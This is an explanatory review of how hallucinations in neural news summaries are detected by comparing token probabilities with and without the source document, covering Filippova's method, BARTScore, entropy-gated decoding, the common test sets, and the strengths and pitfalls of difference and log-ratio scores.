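# Detecting hallucination in summaries by comparing word probabilities with and without the source document

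## Summaries, unsupported content and token probabilities

Automatic summarization shortens a document while keeping its main content. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document, while abstractive systems write new ones. For some years, most abstractive systems have been neural networks trained on large collections of documents and their summaries. These networks write fluently, but they also produce statements that the document doesn't support, which researchers call hallucination. Finding hallucinations by hand is slow because someone has to read the whole document.

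Some automatic checks for hallucination compare the probabilities that a neural summarizer gives each word of a summary with and without the source (the document to summarize) as input. If the source does not make a word more likely, the word may come from general language patterns the model has learned, which is a reason to suspect it. Since 2020, researchers have built a series of detectors on this comparison. The detectors are reference-free, meaning that they need the source and the summary but no human-written summary to compare with.

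### What counts as a hallucination

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the source does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count as hallucinations.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council voted to close the ferry terminal and that the mayor, Ruth Adler, opposed the closure. A summarizer writes, "Mayor Ruth Adler backed the closure of the ferry terminal." The mayor and the closure are both in the source, but the summary gets her position wrong. This is an intrinsic error, a statement that misuses or contradicts material in the source. Another summarizer writes, "The council will close the ferry terminal, which opened in 1962." The opening date is not in the source, so this is an extrinsic error, a statement that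 adds material from elsewhere.

If the terminal did open in 1962, the sentence is true but still a hallucination. The field therefore distinguishes faithfulness, or consistency, which is a summary's agreement with its source, from factuality, which is its agreement with the world. A summary can also be faithful but false. For example, if the newspaper misprinted the month and the terminal will close in July, a summary that repeats "June" agrees with the source but is wrong about the closure.

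Papers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that some authors take the source as the "fact", so that factuality and faithfulness mean the same thing. The survey also defines the two error types slightly differently, reserving "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. Maynez and colleagues discussed a summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article merely failed to confirm. They counted the error as intrinsic because the summary misused a name from the article, but under the survey's definition it would be extrinsic. Counts of the two types from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

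Whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that is not in the source is a matter of preference. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions because human writers also use background knowledge. This made little difference in their data, since over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions not supported by the source) were wrong.

### Scoring a text by its probability

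Most of the summarizers in this literature are encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the source into numerical vectors. The decoder then produces the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens of the summary so far. Write x for the source and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the tokens of the summary. The conditional probability of token number t is p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), and the probability of the whole summary is the product of these:

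p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

If a three-token summary has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.04. Every further token shrinks the product, so a long summary ends up with a tiny probability however good it is. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Here the average (with natural logarithms) is about −1.07, mostly because of the token with probability 0.1.

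This calculation works on any summary, whether it was written by the scoring model, another system or a person. In forced decoding, the encoder receives the source as usual, but the decoder has to follow a fixed text. At each position, one reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next, then continues from that token even if the model gave another token a higher probability. The same procedure without the source gives the unconditional probability of each token.

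The technique came to summarization from machine translation. Thompson and Post presented the Prism metric in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020). Prism uses a paraphrasing model to force-decode a machine translation, given a human translation of the same sentence. *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics* (2022) describes the full procedure, which puts the human translation into the encoder and the machine translation into the decoder, then swaps them and averages the scores from both runs.

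The simplest likelihood score for summaries is BARTScore, which Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, built on the pre-trained encoder-decoder model BART. It is the average conditional log probability of the summary's tokens:

BARTScore = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Yuan and colleagues wrote the score as a weighted sum with equal weights, while *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the average. The score can be computed in several directions, such as from a human-written summary to the machine's. To judge faithfulness, it is computed from source to summary and needs no reference. Yuan and colleagues tested the plain BART model and a version further trained on news summaries, which did better on all the factuality tests. They also tried unequal token weights, but no scheme beat equal weights. One scheme weighted each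 token by its prior probability, computed from the summary alone, so it already used the unconditional probability, but as a weight rather than a term to subtract.

A token's likelihood depends on more than whether the source supports it. A token may have a low probability because the source does not support it, or because the summary words a supported point unusually. It can also have a high probability regardless of the source. For example, "Kingdom" is almost certain after "the Prime Minister of the United". Subtracting the token's probability without the source is meant to remove this last effect, but contrast scores of this kind do not beat BARTScore on every test set.

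### Two news collections and the test sets built on them

Nearly all the evidence comes from two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles averaging roughly 650 to 760 words with bullet-point highlights of about 50 words. XSum, introduced by Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with single-sentence summaries of about 23 words. About 17 percent of the words in the CNN/DailyMail summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 36 percent in XSum. For two-word sequences, the shares are 54 and 83 percent. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail tend to copy even more than the human editors did, often whole sentences.

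Each XSum summary is the introductory sentence of a news article, which Narayan and colleagues removed and used as the summary of the remaining text. A journalist who gives a first name or a date in the opening sentence has little reason to repeat it later, so the summary can contain details that the remaining text lacks. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9 percent of the human-written XSum summaries they examined. A model trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported details, and it will tend to generate plausible names and dates even without the source document.

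Several groups have gathered human judgments of machine summaries from these collections. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a small set, known as QAGS after the paper's metric. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) and *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) introduced larger ones. The XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues are often called XSumFaith. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) combined six existing sets into one benchmark.

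| Test set | Summaries | Judges | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 235 CNN/DailyMail, 239 XSum | 3 crowd workers | each sentence: consistent or not |
| XSumFaith | 2,500 XSum (500 articles, 4 systems and the human summary) | 3 trained annotators | unsupported spans, intrinsic or extrinsic |
| SummEval | 1,600 CNN/DailyMail (100 articles, 16 systems) | 3 experts, 5 crowd workers | consistency of the summary, from 1 to 5 |
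| FRANK | 1,250 CNN/DailyMail, 1,000 XSum | 3 crowd workers | each sentence: factual or not, and the type of error |
| SummaC | 5,617 for validation, 5,212 for testing | those of the six sets | one label per summary: consistent or inconsistent |

In QAGS, annotators decide by majority vote whether the article supports each sentence, and the summary's score is the average over its sentences, so a one-sentence XSum summary can only score 0 or 1. Before the judging, Wang and colleagues put the missing opening sentence back into the XSum articles, because errors were hard to identify without it. A detector that receives only the body of the article may therefore flag a name that the annotators saw in the opening sentence. The annotators also agreed less on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

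In SummEval, the crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so the experts' ratings should be used. Most systems in it score close to the maximum for consistency. BART averages 4.94 out of 5, and taking the first three sentences of the article as the summary gets 4.98. Two weak systems average about 3.3 and 3.4, and presumably produced much of the unsupported content that a detector can find in the set. Papers differ on the size of the set, though *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) counts 1,700 summaries from 17 models and the SummaC version also has 1,700.

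FRANK has the most detailed labels. It has three groups of error types: errors inside a statement (a wrong person, action or place), errors in the links between statements, and content that nobody can verify from the article. Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one error in 43 percent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92 percent of the XSum summaries.

SummaC combines six datasets: XSumFaith, SummEval, FRANK, CoGenSumm, Polytope and FactCC. To give each summary a single yes-or-no label, Laban and colleagues count a SummEval summary as consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5. They count an XSumFaith summary as inconsistent if it contains any hallucination, even a factually correct one. They find that 10.2 percent of XSumFaith summaries are consistent, whereas Maynez and colleagues reported between 21 and 27 percent for every source of summaries. The figures probably differ because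 Maynez and colleagues called a summary hallucinated only when all three annotators had marked the same word.

### How a score is judged

When the human judgments are ratings, researchers compute a correlation between them and the detector's scores. All three common coefficients range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points in a plot of scores against ratings lie to a straight line. It is sensitive to the size of the differences, so a few extreme scores can change it substantially.

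Spearman correlation does the same calculation on the ranks of the scores and ratings. It is high when a detector puts the summaries in the right order, however unevenly its scores are spaced.

Kendall correlation works on pairs. Take every pair of summaries, count the pairs that detector and humans put in the same order, subtract those they put in opposite order, and divide by the number of pairs. (Versions differ in their treatment of ties.)

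These coefficients can describe individual summaries or, after averaging, whole systems. System-level coefficients tend to be high, but they are calculated from few data points (16 in SummEval).

Pooling summaries from different collections can also inflate a detector's correlation with human judgment. XSum summaries contain more errors than CNN/DailyMail summaries, and many detectors also give them lower scores because they copy less. A detector that only recognized the collection would therefore correlate with human judgment on the pooled data. Pagnoni and colleagues found a similar problem with FEQA, a metric based on question answering. Its scores rose with the human ratings across all of FRANK, but hardly at all within the output of any one system. They recommend partial correlations, which hold system and collection constant, and FEQA's was zero.

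Results are therefore safer to read one collection at a time. Yuan and colleagues reported that the version of BARTScore with extra training on CNN/DailyMail reached a Pearson correlation of 0.735 on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS and 0.184 on the XSum part. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, reported 0.673 and 0.080 for BARTScore on the same two parts. The scores differ far more between collections than between papers, but the papers still differ enough that gaps of a few hundredths between rival detectors deserve little weight.

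The usual measure for yes-or-no labels is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the detector passes and the share of inconsistent summaries that it flags. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 90.6 percent of the SummEval summaries in SummaC are consistent, so a detector that passed every summary would score 90.6 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing.

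A probability score needs a threshold to become a yes-or-no judgment, and SummaC generously allows a separate one for each of its six datasets, chosen on validation data. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that the best thresholds were higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum for every detector they tried, so a user who applies one fixed threshold to mixed documents should expect worse results.

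Tang and colleagues also sorted the summaries in nine annotated sets by the age of the system that wrote them. In the CNN/DailyMail test data, 2,166 of 3,100 summaries came from networks older than the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another 375 came from early Transformers and 559 from BART and its contemporaries. None came from a large language model like ChatGPT. Such models make fewer of the obvious mistakes. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), annotators found human-written summaries notably less consistent than GPT-4's on some tasks, including code and the Multi-News collection. Detectors also did worse on newer systems in CNN/DailyMail, where balanced accuracy fell by about 10 points on average between the oldest group of systems and the newest. XSum showed no clear trend. None of the nine detectors tested was a likelihood or contrast score, so the size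 of the drop for those methods is unknown.

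## The first detector: a language model that predicts a word better without the source

The earliest of these detectors was used to label noisy training data, not to grade summaries. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) introduced it for a related task, turning tables of facts into one-sentence biographies. The data came from WikiBio, which pairs 728,321 fact tables from English Wikipedia with the first sentence of each article. The sentence often includes facts that are missing from the table. For example, the table for the cyclist Kian Emadi lists his name, discipline and teams, while the sentence also gives his date of birth and calls him British. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti et al., 2021) cites a count that found such additions in about 62 percent of the sentences. The summaries in XSum, a news summarization dataset,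 also include facts that are missing from their source articles.

The simplest way to find such pairs is word overlap, which scores each sentence by the share of its words that do not appear in the table. Filippova tried this, but it counts every paraphrase as unsupported and only makes sense when the source and target use much the same vocabulary. Her alternative compares two language models.

### Two models trained on the same sentences

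Filippova trained two models of identical design on the same biographies. The conditional model received the table as input, while the unconditional model received no input and could only learn how such sentences are usually worded. She then ran both models over each training sentence by forced decoding and compared the probabilities they gave to each token.

A token is suspect when the unconditional model, which does not see the source, gives it a higher probability than the conditional model, which does. When a sentence follows the source table, the conditional model predicts better because it has more information. If the table lists a birth month, for example, the conditional model puts most of its probability on that month, while the unconditional model spreads its probability about evenly over all twelve. When the sentence departs from the table, the conditional model still puts most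 of its probability on words related to the table, leaving little for other words. The unconditional model gives a small probability to every common continuation, so its probability for the token can be higher.

The score of a sentence y with source x is the share of its m tokens that meet two conditions:

score(x, y) = (1/m) × (number of tokens yₜ with ŷₜ ≠ yₜ and p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) > p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x))

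Here ŷₜ is the token that the conditional model ranks first at position t. A token therefore counts only if the conditional model does not rank it first and the unconditional model assigns it a higher probability than the conditional model does. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Filippova's example is a sentence of the form "first-name last-name is a french writer", with a table that gives the profession but not the nationality. After "is a", the conditional model's top prediction is "writer". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "writer" a probability of 0.90 and "french" 0.01, while the unconditional model gives "french" 0.03. The token "french" counts toward the score because the conditional model's top prediction is wrong and the unconditional model gives "french" a higher probability. The next token, "writer", does not count because the conditional model now ranks it first. If no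 other token counts, the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Requiring a wrong prediction keeps trivial gaps out of the score. The two models might give "is" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98, a difference that has nothing to do with the table. Requiring a higher unconditional probability avoids penalizing ordinary variation in wording, where the conditional model ranked another phrase higher but still gave the actual one a higher probability than the unconditional model did. The size of the gap doesn't affect the score, so a token three times as likely without the source counts as much as one three hundred times as likely.

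### Steering a model with the score

Filippova used the score to control what a new model wrote. She sorted the training pairs into five equal bands, from cleanest to noisiest, and put a tag for the band in front of each table. The model trained on all the pairs and learned which kind of sentence went with which tag. At generation time, it always received the cleanest band's tag.

Filippova also tried discarding the noisy pairs instead of tagging them, keeping only the cleanest fifth of the data as measured by word overlap. On PARENT, a metric that checks the output against the table as well as the reference sentence, precision barely rose (from 75.9 to 76.3) and recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Tagging keeps the noisy sentences as examples of fluent writing.

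For the human evaluation, she collected three ratings for each output on 200 test examples. Raters judged fluency and faithfulness, and measured coverage by counting the table cells that each sentence expressed.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage (cells) | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 93% |
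| Tags from the two language models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 96% |

The language-model score raised the share of faithful sentences by 15 points without reducing coverage. Word overlap raised it by 25 points but reduced coverage slightly. Filippova wrote that the language-model score did better with the human raters, but this is true only for fluency and coverage, while word overlap, the simpler method, did better on faithfulness.

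Its lead shrinks from 10 points to 2 when "mostly faithful" sentences also count. Raters often chose that label for plausible inferences, such as calling someone French because the table gives Paris as the place of birth, so much of the difference probably comes from such sentences. The model trained with word overlap also wrote slightly shorter outputs (17.8 tokens on average against 18.7), which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

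The two scores can differ widely when a sentence contains inferences, as in the training sentence "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager." Word overlap gives it a high hallucination score because the table has no field for occupation and does not contain the word "yugoslav". The language-model score is zero. Filippova explains that "footballer" and "manager" follow from the names of his clubs and from a field listing his years as a manager. The conditional model had learned these associations from other biographies.

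This tolerance is useful because a good summary also draws inferences. But the conditional model learns what usually goes with a source rather than what the source establishes, so the detector can miss an error that fits those associations. A player whose clubs were all in Yugoslavia was probably Yugoslav, but if he had been a foreigner, the score would very likely still have been zero.

Rebuffel and colleagues objected that a single score per sentence is too coarse. The sentence about Emadi has his name and sport right but his birth date and nationality are unsupported, and a sentence-level tag marks all of it as equally noisy. They labeled individual words instead and compared the two approaches on a deliberately noisy version of ToTTo, another table-to-text collection. Raters found 55.9 percent of the word-level model's sentences fully factual, against 32.4 percent for a model with sentence-level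 tags. Those tags came from word overlap, so the experiment did not test the language-model score. That method checks each token separately and loses detail only when it averages the results.

### Why the rule fails on a model's own output

Filippova's rule works on training sentences because people wrote them, and people often choose words that a model would not have ranked first. But a summarizer that uses greedy decoding picks its top-ranked token at every step. If the same model is also the conditional model, its predictions always match the summary, so no token meets the first condition and every summary scores zero. Random sampling produces some mismatches, as does beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and picks the best complete one. But these mismatches depend on chance or the search procedure as well as on the source.

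One solution is to score the summary with an independent model, which will not always agree with the summarizer. But the scoring model may still make the same mistakes if it learned from the same noisy document-summary pairs. For example, two models trained on XSum could both rank the same unsupported first name highest, and the rule would then miss it.

The other way is to change the rule. In a test on the names, dates and numbers in summaries, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) dropped the comparison with the top prediction and instead required that the entity be absent from the source (*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*). One can also drop the condition altogether and measure the gap between the two probabilities, using the probability difference or the log ratio.

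Even with a changed rule, hallucinations are hard to detect in a summarizer's own output. A token that the summarizer ranked first already has the highest conditional probability, so its unconditional probability is usually higher only when the conditional one is fairly low, meaning the summarizer was unsure. The method therefore works best if the summarizer hallucinates when it is unsure and then chooses words that are common regardless of the source.

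### Uncertainty at the start of a hallucination

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed exactly this account. They suggested that a summarizer unsure of the next token defaults to text that occurred often in its training data. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the summarizer's distribution over the next token:

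H = −Σ p(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) × log p(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

With natural logarithms, a distribution spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

They used 500 XSum articles whose summaries Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They ran two summarizers over these summaries, a Transformer trained only on XSum and a version of BART. For one summarizer, entropy averaged 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported span and 2.39 at supported tokens, roughly the difference between an even choice among 22 tokens and one among 11. For the other, it averaged 4.20 at the first token of an unsupported span and either 3.69 or 3.81 at supported tokens. The main text and the appendix differ on that last value and on which summarizer is which. Later tokens in unsupported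 spans averaged 2.45 and 3.74, close to the averages for supported tokens.

This experiment used the human-written summaries, so the figures show only that a summarizer is less certain where a journalist added something the article lacks. They don't show that the summarizer hallucinates at those points in its own summaries. Some of the gap may also come from the type of word, since names and numbers are harder to predict than "of" or "the".

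Machine-written text shows a similar pattern. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, used the language model Flan-T5 XL to score XSum summaries written by older systems. The average conditional probability was about 0.2 where a hallucination began and between 0.5 and 0.6 for tokens outside hallucinations, with a wide spread. They suggest that a summarizer can start a sentence that it can't finish using the source. After "I live in", the next words should name a place, and if the source mentions none, many places are about equally likely.

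Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined responses by four chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral, on tasks that included summarization. They used AUROC to measure how well entropy separates hallucinated tokens from supported ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token has higher entropy than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated span and only slightly above 0.5 for the later ones. Once a model has written a wrong first name, for example, a matching surname is easy to predict. The spans had a median length of six to eight tokens, so entropy barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from supported ones.

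Outside summarization, Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, found that error rates rose steeply with entropy. In image captions from four models, at most 3 percent of the verbs were wrong for the picture when entropy was below 0.8, compared with 22 to 44 percent when it was above 4.0. For sentences written from tables, raters judged 99 percent of those in the lowest 5 percent by average uncertainty to be faithful, compared with 41 percent of those in the highest 5 percent.

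Xiao and Wang also trained several copies of each captioning model to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is the spread of probability over many words within each copy, which may mean that the input allows several good continuations. The other is disagreement between copies that are each confident, which means that the models lack knowledge. In all four models, disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for spread), which fits the idea that models hallucinate when they haven't learned enough.

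### What an uncertain model falls back on

Entropy shows only that a model is unsure. The evidence that an unsure model then turns to frequent text is less direct. An early observation comes from image captioning. According to Xiao and Wang, Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018 that captioning models' predictions agreed more with a language model trained on captions alone than with a model trained to recognize objects. For example, "a fork beside a plate" is a likely phrase even if the photograph shows no fork.

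Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a general tendency of this kind in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on eight datasets, nearly all of images, with inputs less and less like the training data. The predictions drifted toward a constant, which was often close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction is how often each label occurs in the training data. They traced the drift to weaker signals in the later layers, which let fixed terms that do not depend on the input dominate the output. This is a close parallel to Filippova's method, where the unconditional model is trained to make the best prediction without the input. But they studied classifiers and regression models, not summarizers, and the tendency had exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network.

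When a language model is unsure, the text it falls back on can follow the answers to its unfamiliar training examples rather than what is most frequent overall. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 further on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the answers were spread evenly for questions the model could already handle, but were only B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, and the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

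On XSum, this would mean that when the source doesn't support a detail, the summarizer writes what journalists typically wrote in the same situation, such as a plausible first name or town. An unconditional model trained on all the summaries only approximates this behavior.

A model that falls back may repeat itself instead of inventing something. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked language models for lists longer than the true answer, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings. Small models tended to repeat earlier items, while larger ones added false but plausible items. For questions about made-up people, the share of invented answers rose from about 15 percent in models with under a billion parameters to over 30 percent in larger ones. More training and instruction tuning had a similar effect. Stronger models are therefore more prone to plausible inventions,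 which are harder to spot than repetition.

### Subtracting the unconditional term only when entropy is high

If uncertain summarizers do favor common words, a penalty on common words at those moments should reduce hallucination. Van der Poel and colleagues built this into decoding. Their rule scores each candidate for the next token as follows:

score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) − λ × uₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

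The switch uₜ is 1 if the entropy at that step reaches a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. When uₜ is 1, the rule subtracts λ times the unconditional log probability. Otherwise, the summarizer decodes as usual. For the Transformer, a search over settings gave λ ≈ 0.13 and τ ≈ 3.56.

Suppose entropy is high and two candidate words remain. The common word has a probability of 0.12 with the source and 0.30 without it. The rarer word, which appears in the article, has a probability of 0.10 with the source and 0.001 without it. Ordinary decoding would choose the common word. With λ = 0.13, the common word scores −2.12 + 0.16 = −1.96 and the rarer word scores −2.30 + 0.90 = −1.40, so the rarer word is chosen instead.

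Van der Poel and colleagues tested the rule on known hallucinations in the annotated human-written summaries. For the Transformer, the first tokens of unsupported spans fell by an average of 1,272 places in the ranking of the vocabulary, and supported tokens fell by 987. For BART, the drops were 552 and 275. The rule therefore penalizes supported words too, though less, and the differences in rank are uncertain because the standard errors are around 100 places. The average scores separated the two groups more clearly for the Transformer. The test also favored the method, because the researchers had tuned λ and τ on the same 500 examples to make the first hallucinated tokens less likely.

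For newly generated summaries, the only evidence comes from automatic metrics. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the human-written summary, hardly changed. FACTScore, which uses a hallucination classifier trained for XSum, rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the Transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. FactCC, a consistency classifier trained on CNN/DailyMail, fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the Transformer and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. Van der Poel and colleagues trusted FACTScore more because of its training data. That is reasonable, but two metrics that move in opposite directions are weak evidence for an improvement.

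The sample summaries are also mixed. The source article reports that a drunk driver hit and killed a motorcyclist, an off-duty police support officer. With the new rule, BART wrote "a drink-driver" instead of "a man", which is correct and more specific. The Transformer had mentioned the death of one man, but with the new rule it wrongly described a crash "which killed a couple".

The rule had almost no effect in a later test on BART. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on 11,333 XSum articles in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*. AlignScore, a learned measure of consistency with the source, rose from 60.02 to 60.09, and ROUGE-L stayed at 35.90.

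Chae and colleagues argued that the unconditional model was the wrong comparison, because how common a word is depends on the topic. In one example, an official had predicted that many Scottish businesses would have a successful 2017, but BART, using van der Poel's rule, wrote that the Scottish Chambers of Commerce had "issued a warning". "Warning" is more common in economic news than in news overall, so using a general language model penalizes it too little. Chae and colleagues instead gave the language model three keywords from the article, so that it could estimate how likely each word was for that topic. AlignScore rose to 60.78, a small but statistically significant gain. The same method reached 60.57 without the entropy switch, so the switch contributed little.

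An entropy threshold also cannot help when a model is confidently wrong. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that language models gave despite having the correct knowledge, and found high certainty in 9 to 43 percent of them, depending on the model, prompt and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reported the same phenomenon and found that many correct answers had low certainty. Neither paper studied summaries, where the share of confident hallucinations may differ. Comparing a word's probabilities with and without the source does not require high entropy, so it could in principle catch a confident error if the word is even more likely without the source.

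## What the difference and the log ratio of the two probabilities measure

Filippova's rule counts tokens that are more likely without the source, regardless of the size of the gap. Later detectors measure the gap by subtracting one probability from the other or dividing one by the other. These two methods can give different answers about which word of a summary looks best supported.

### Two scores for the same gap

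Write pₜ for the conditional probability of token number t (with the source) and qₜ for its unconditional probability (without it). The two scores for the token are:

probability difference = pₜ − qₜ

log ratio = log(pₜ / qₜ) = log pₜ − log qₜ

The difference and the log ratio are both positive if the source makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. The difference lies between −1 and 1, while the log ratio has no fixed limits. With natural logarithms, a log ratio of 0.69 means the source doubles the token's probability, and 2.30 means the source multiplies the probability by ten.

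The usual score for a whole summary of m tokens is the average:

average difference = (1/m) × Σ (pₜ − qₜ)

average log ratio = (1/m) × Σ log(pₜ / qₜ)

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) averages the difference over only key tokens, such as nouns and verbs, to compute its metric, CoCo. Jia and colleagues began with the difference and switched to log ratios for their final metric, FFLM. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) uses the average log ratio to test whether language models score a faithful summary above an unfaithful one. Its printed formula takes the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, probably by mistake, since the text describes an average of log-likelihoods over tokens.

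### An illustrative example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. According to the source, a fire closed Mina Kaur's bakery on Tuesday and no one was hurt. Five tokens come from different summaries of it:

| Token | Use in the summary | With source | Without source | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | correct day | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| "a" | harmless article | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
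| "Monday" | wrong day | 0.02 | 0.16 | −0.14 | −2.08 |
| "Hollis" | invented surname | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| "Kaur" | in "the fire injured Kaur", which is false | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 6.91 |

Both scores flag "Monday", because the source makes every day except "Tuesday" less likely. The comparison works best on errors like this, where the summary uses a common word but the source clearly supports a different one.

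The difference is almost zero for both the invented "Hollis" and the harmless "a". A threshold between 0.0001 and 0.05 would separate these two tokens, but it would also flag many correct words that the model predicts equally well with and without the source. Under the log ratio, "Hollis" looks better supported than "a" because the source happens to double its tiny probability.

"Kaur" is the most troubling case. The sentence is false, but the name is in the source, so the source makes it a thousand times more likely. The log ratio ranks it far above the correct "Tuesday", and the difference ranks it second, which is also too high to raise suspicion. Filippova's rule would also miss both "Kaur" and "Hollis", since neither is more likely without the source.

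### Rare words

The two scores are linked by a simple formula:

difference = qₜ × (pₜ / qₜ − 1)

For "Kaur", the difference is 0.0003 × 999, or about 0.30. The difference measures the absolute change in probability, and the log ratio measures the relative change.

The difference always lies between −qₜ and pₜ. If a token has a low probability both with and without the source, as an invented name usually does, the difference is close to zero whether or not the source raises the token's probability.

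The log ratio cannot exceed −log qₜ, since pₜ is at most 1. This maximum is 0.11 for "a", 1.97 for "Tuesday" and 8.11 for "Kaur". Words that are hard to guess without the source, mostly names and numbers, can therefore have much higher log ratios than common words. Their log ratios can also be high or low by accident, because a tiny change in a very small probability means little but can shift the log ratio a lot. If the conditional probability of "Hollis" were 0.00005 instead of 0.0002, its log ratio would drop from 0.69 to −0.69, while its difference would stay near zero.

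The log ratio can be large when both probabilities are tiny and near zero when both are high. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares a large language model with a small one, but the arithmetic is the same as for one summarizer with and without its source. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Its log ratio of 10.6 was higher than that of any sensible continuation. After "unic", the second half of the word "unicorn" had a probability of about 0.99 under both models, and its log ratio was only 0.0006.

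To fix this, they considered only tokens that were at least a tenth as probable under the large model as its top choice. A similar filter in the bakery example would exclude "Hollis" wherever the top token has a probability above 0.002. It could never exclude "Kaur", because the top token's probability is at most 1 and "Kaur" has a probability of 0.30.

Jia and colleagues used logarithms to magnify changes in low probabilities, because earlier work had found that tokens a summarizer predicts poorly during training tend to be unfaithful. When they removed the logarithms from FFLM, its Pearson correlation with human judgments fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on the XSum part of QAGS and from 0.27 to 0.20 on the XSum part of FRANK. On SummEval, it rose slightly, from 0.563 to 0.569. FFLM also includes other comparisons, so the test does not isolate the effect of logarithms on the plain score. Still, it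 suggests that logarithms help most with XSum's short, heavily reworded summaries.

### What an average hides

Suppose one token in a 20-token summary changes from "Tuesday" to "Monday". That token's difference falls by 0.70, so the average difference falls by only 0.035, or by 0.014 in a 50-token summary. The average log ratio falls by 0.18 in the shorter summary and 0.07 in the longer one.

Harmless changes of wording can easily affect the average log ratio more than the wrong weekday does. If a 20-token summary correctly mentions Kaur, replacing her name with a "she" that is equally likely with and without the source lowers the average by about 0.35, nearly twice as much as the wrong weekday does. High scores can also cancel low ones. With the numbers above, a single "Kaur" outweighs three tokens that score as badly as "Monday".

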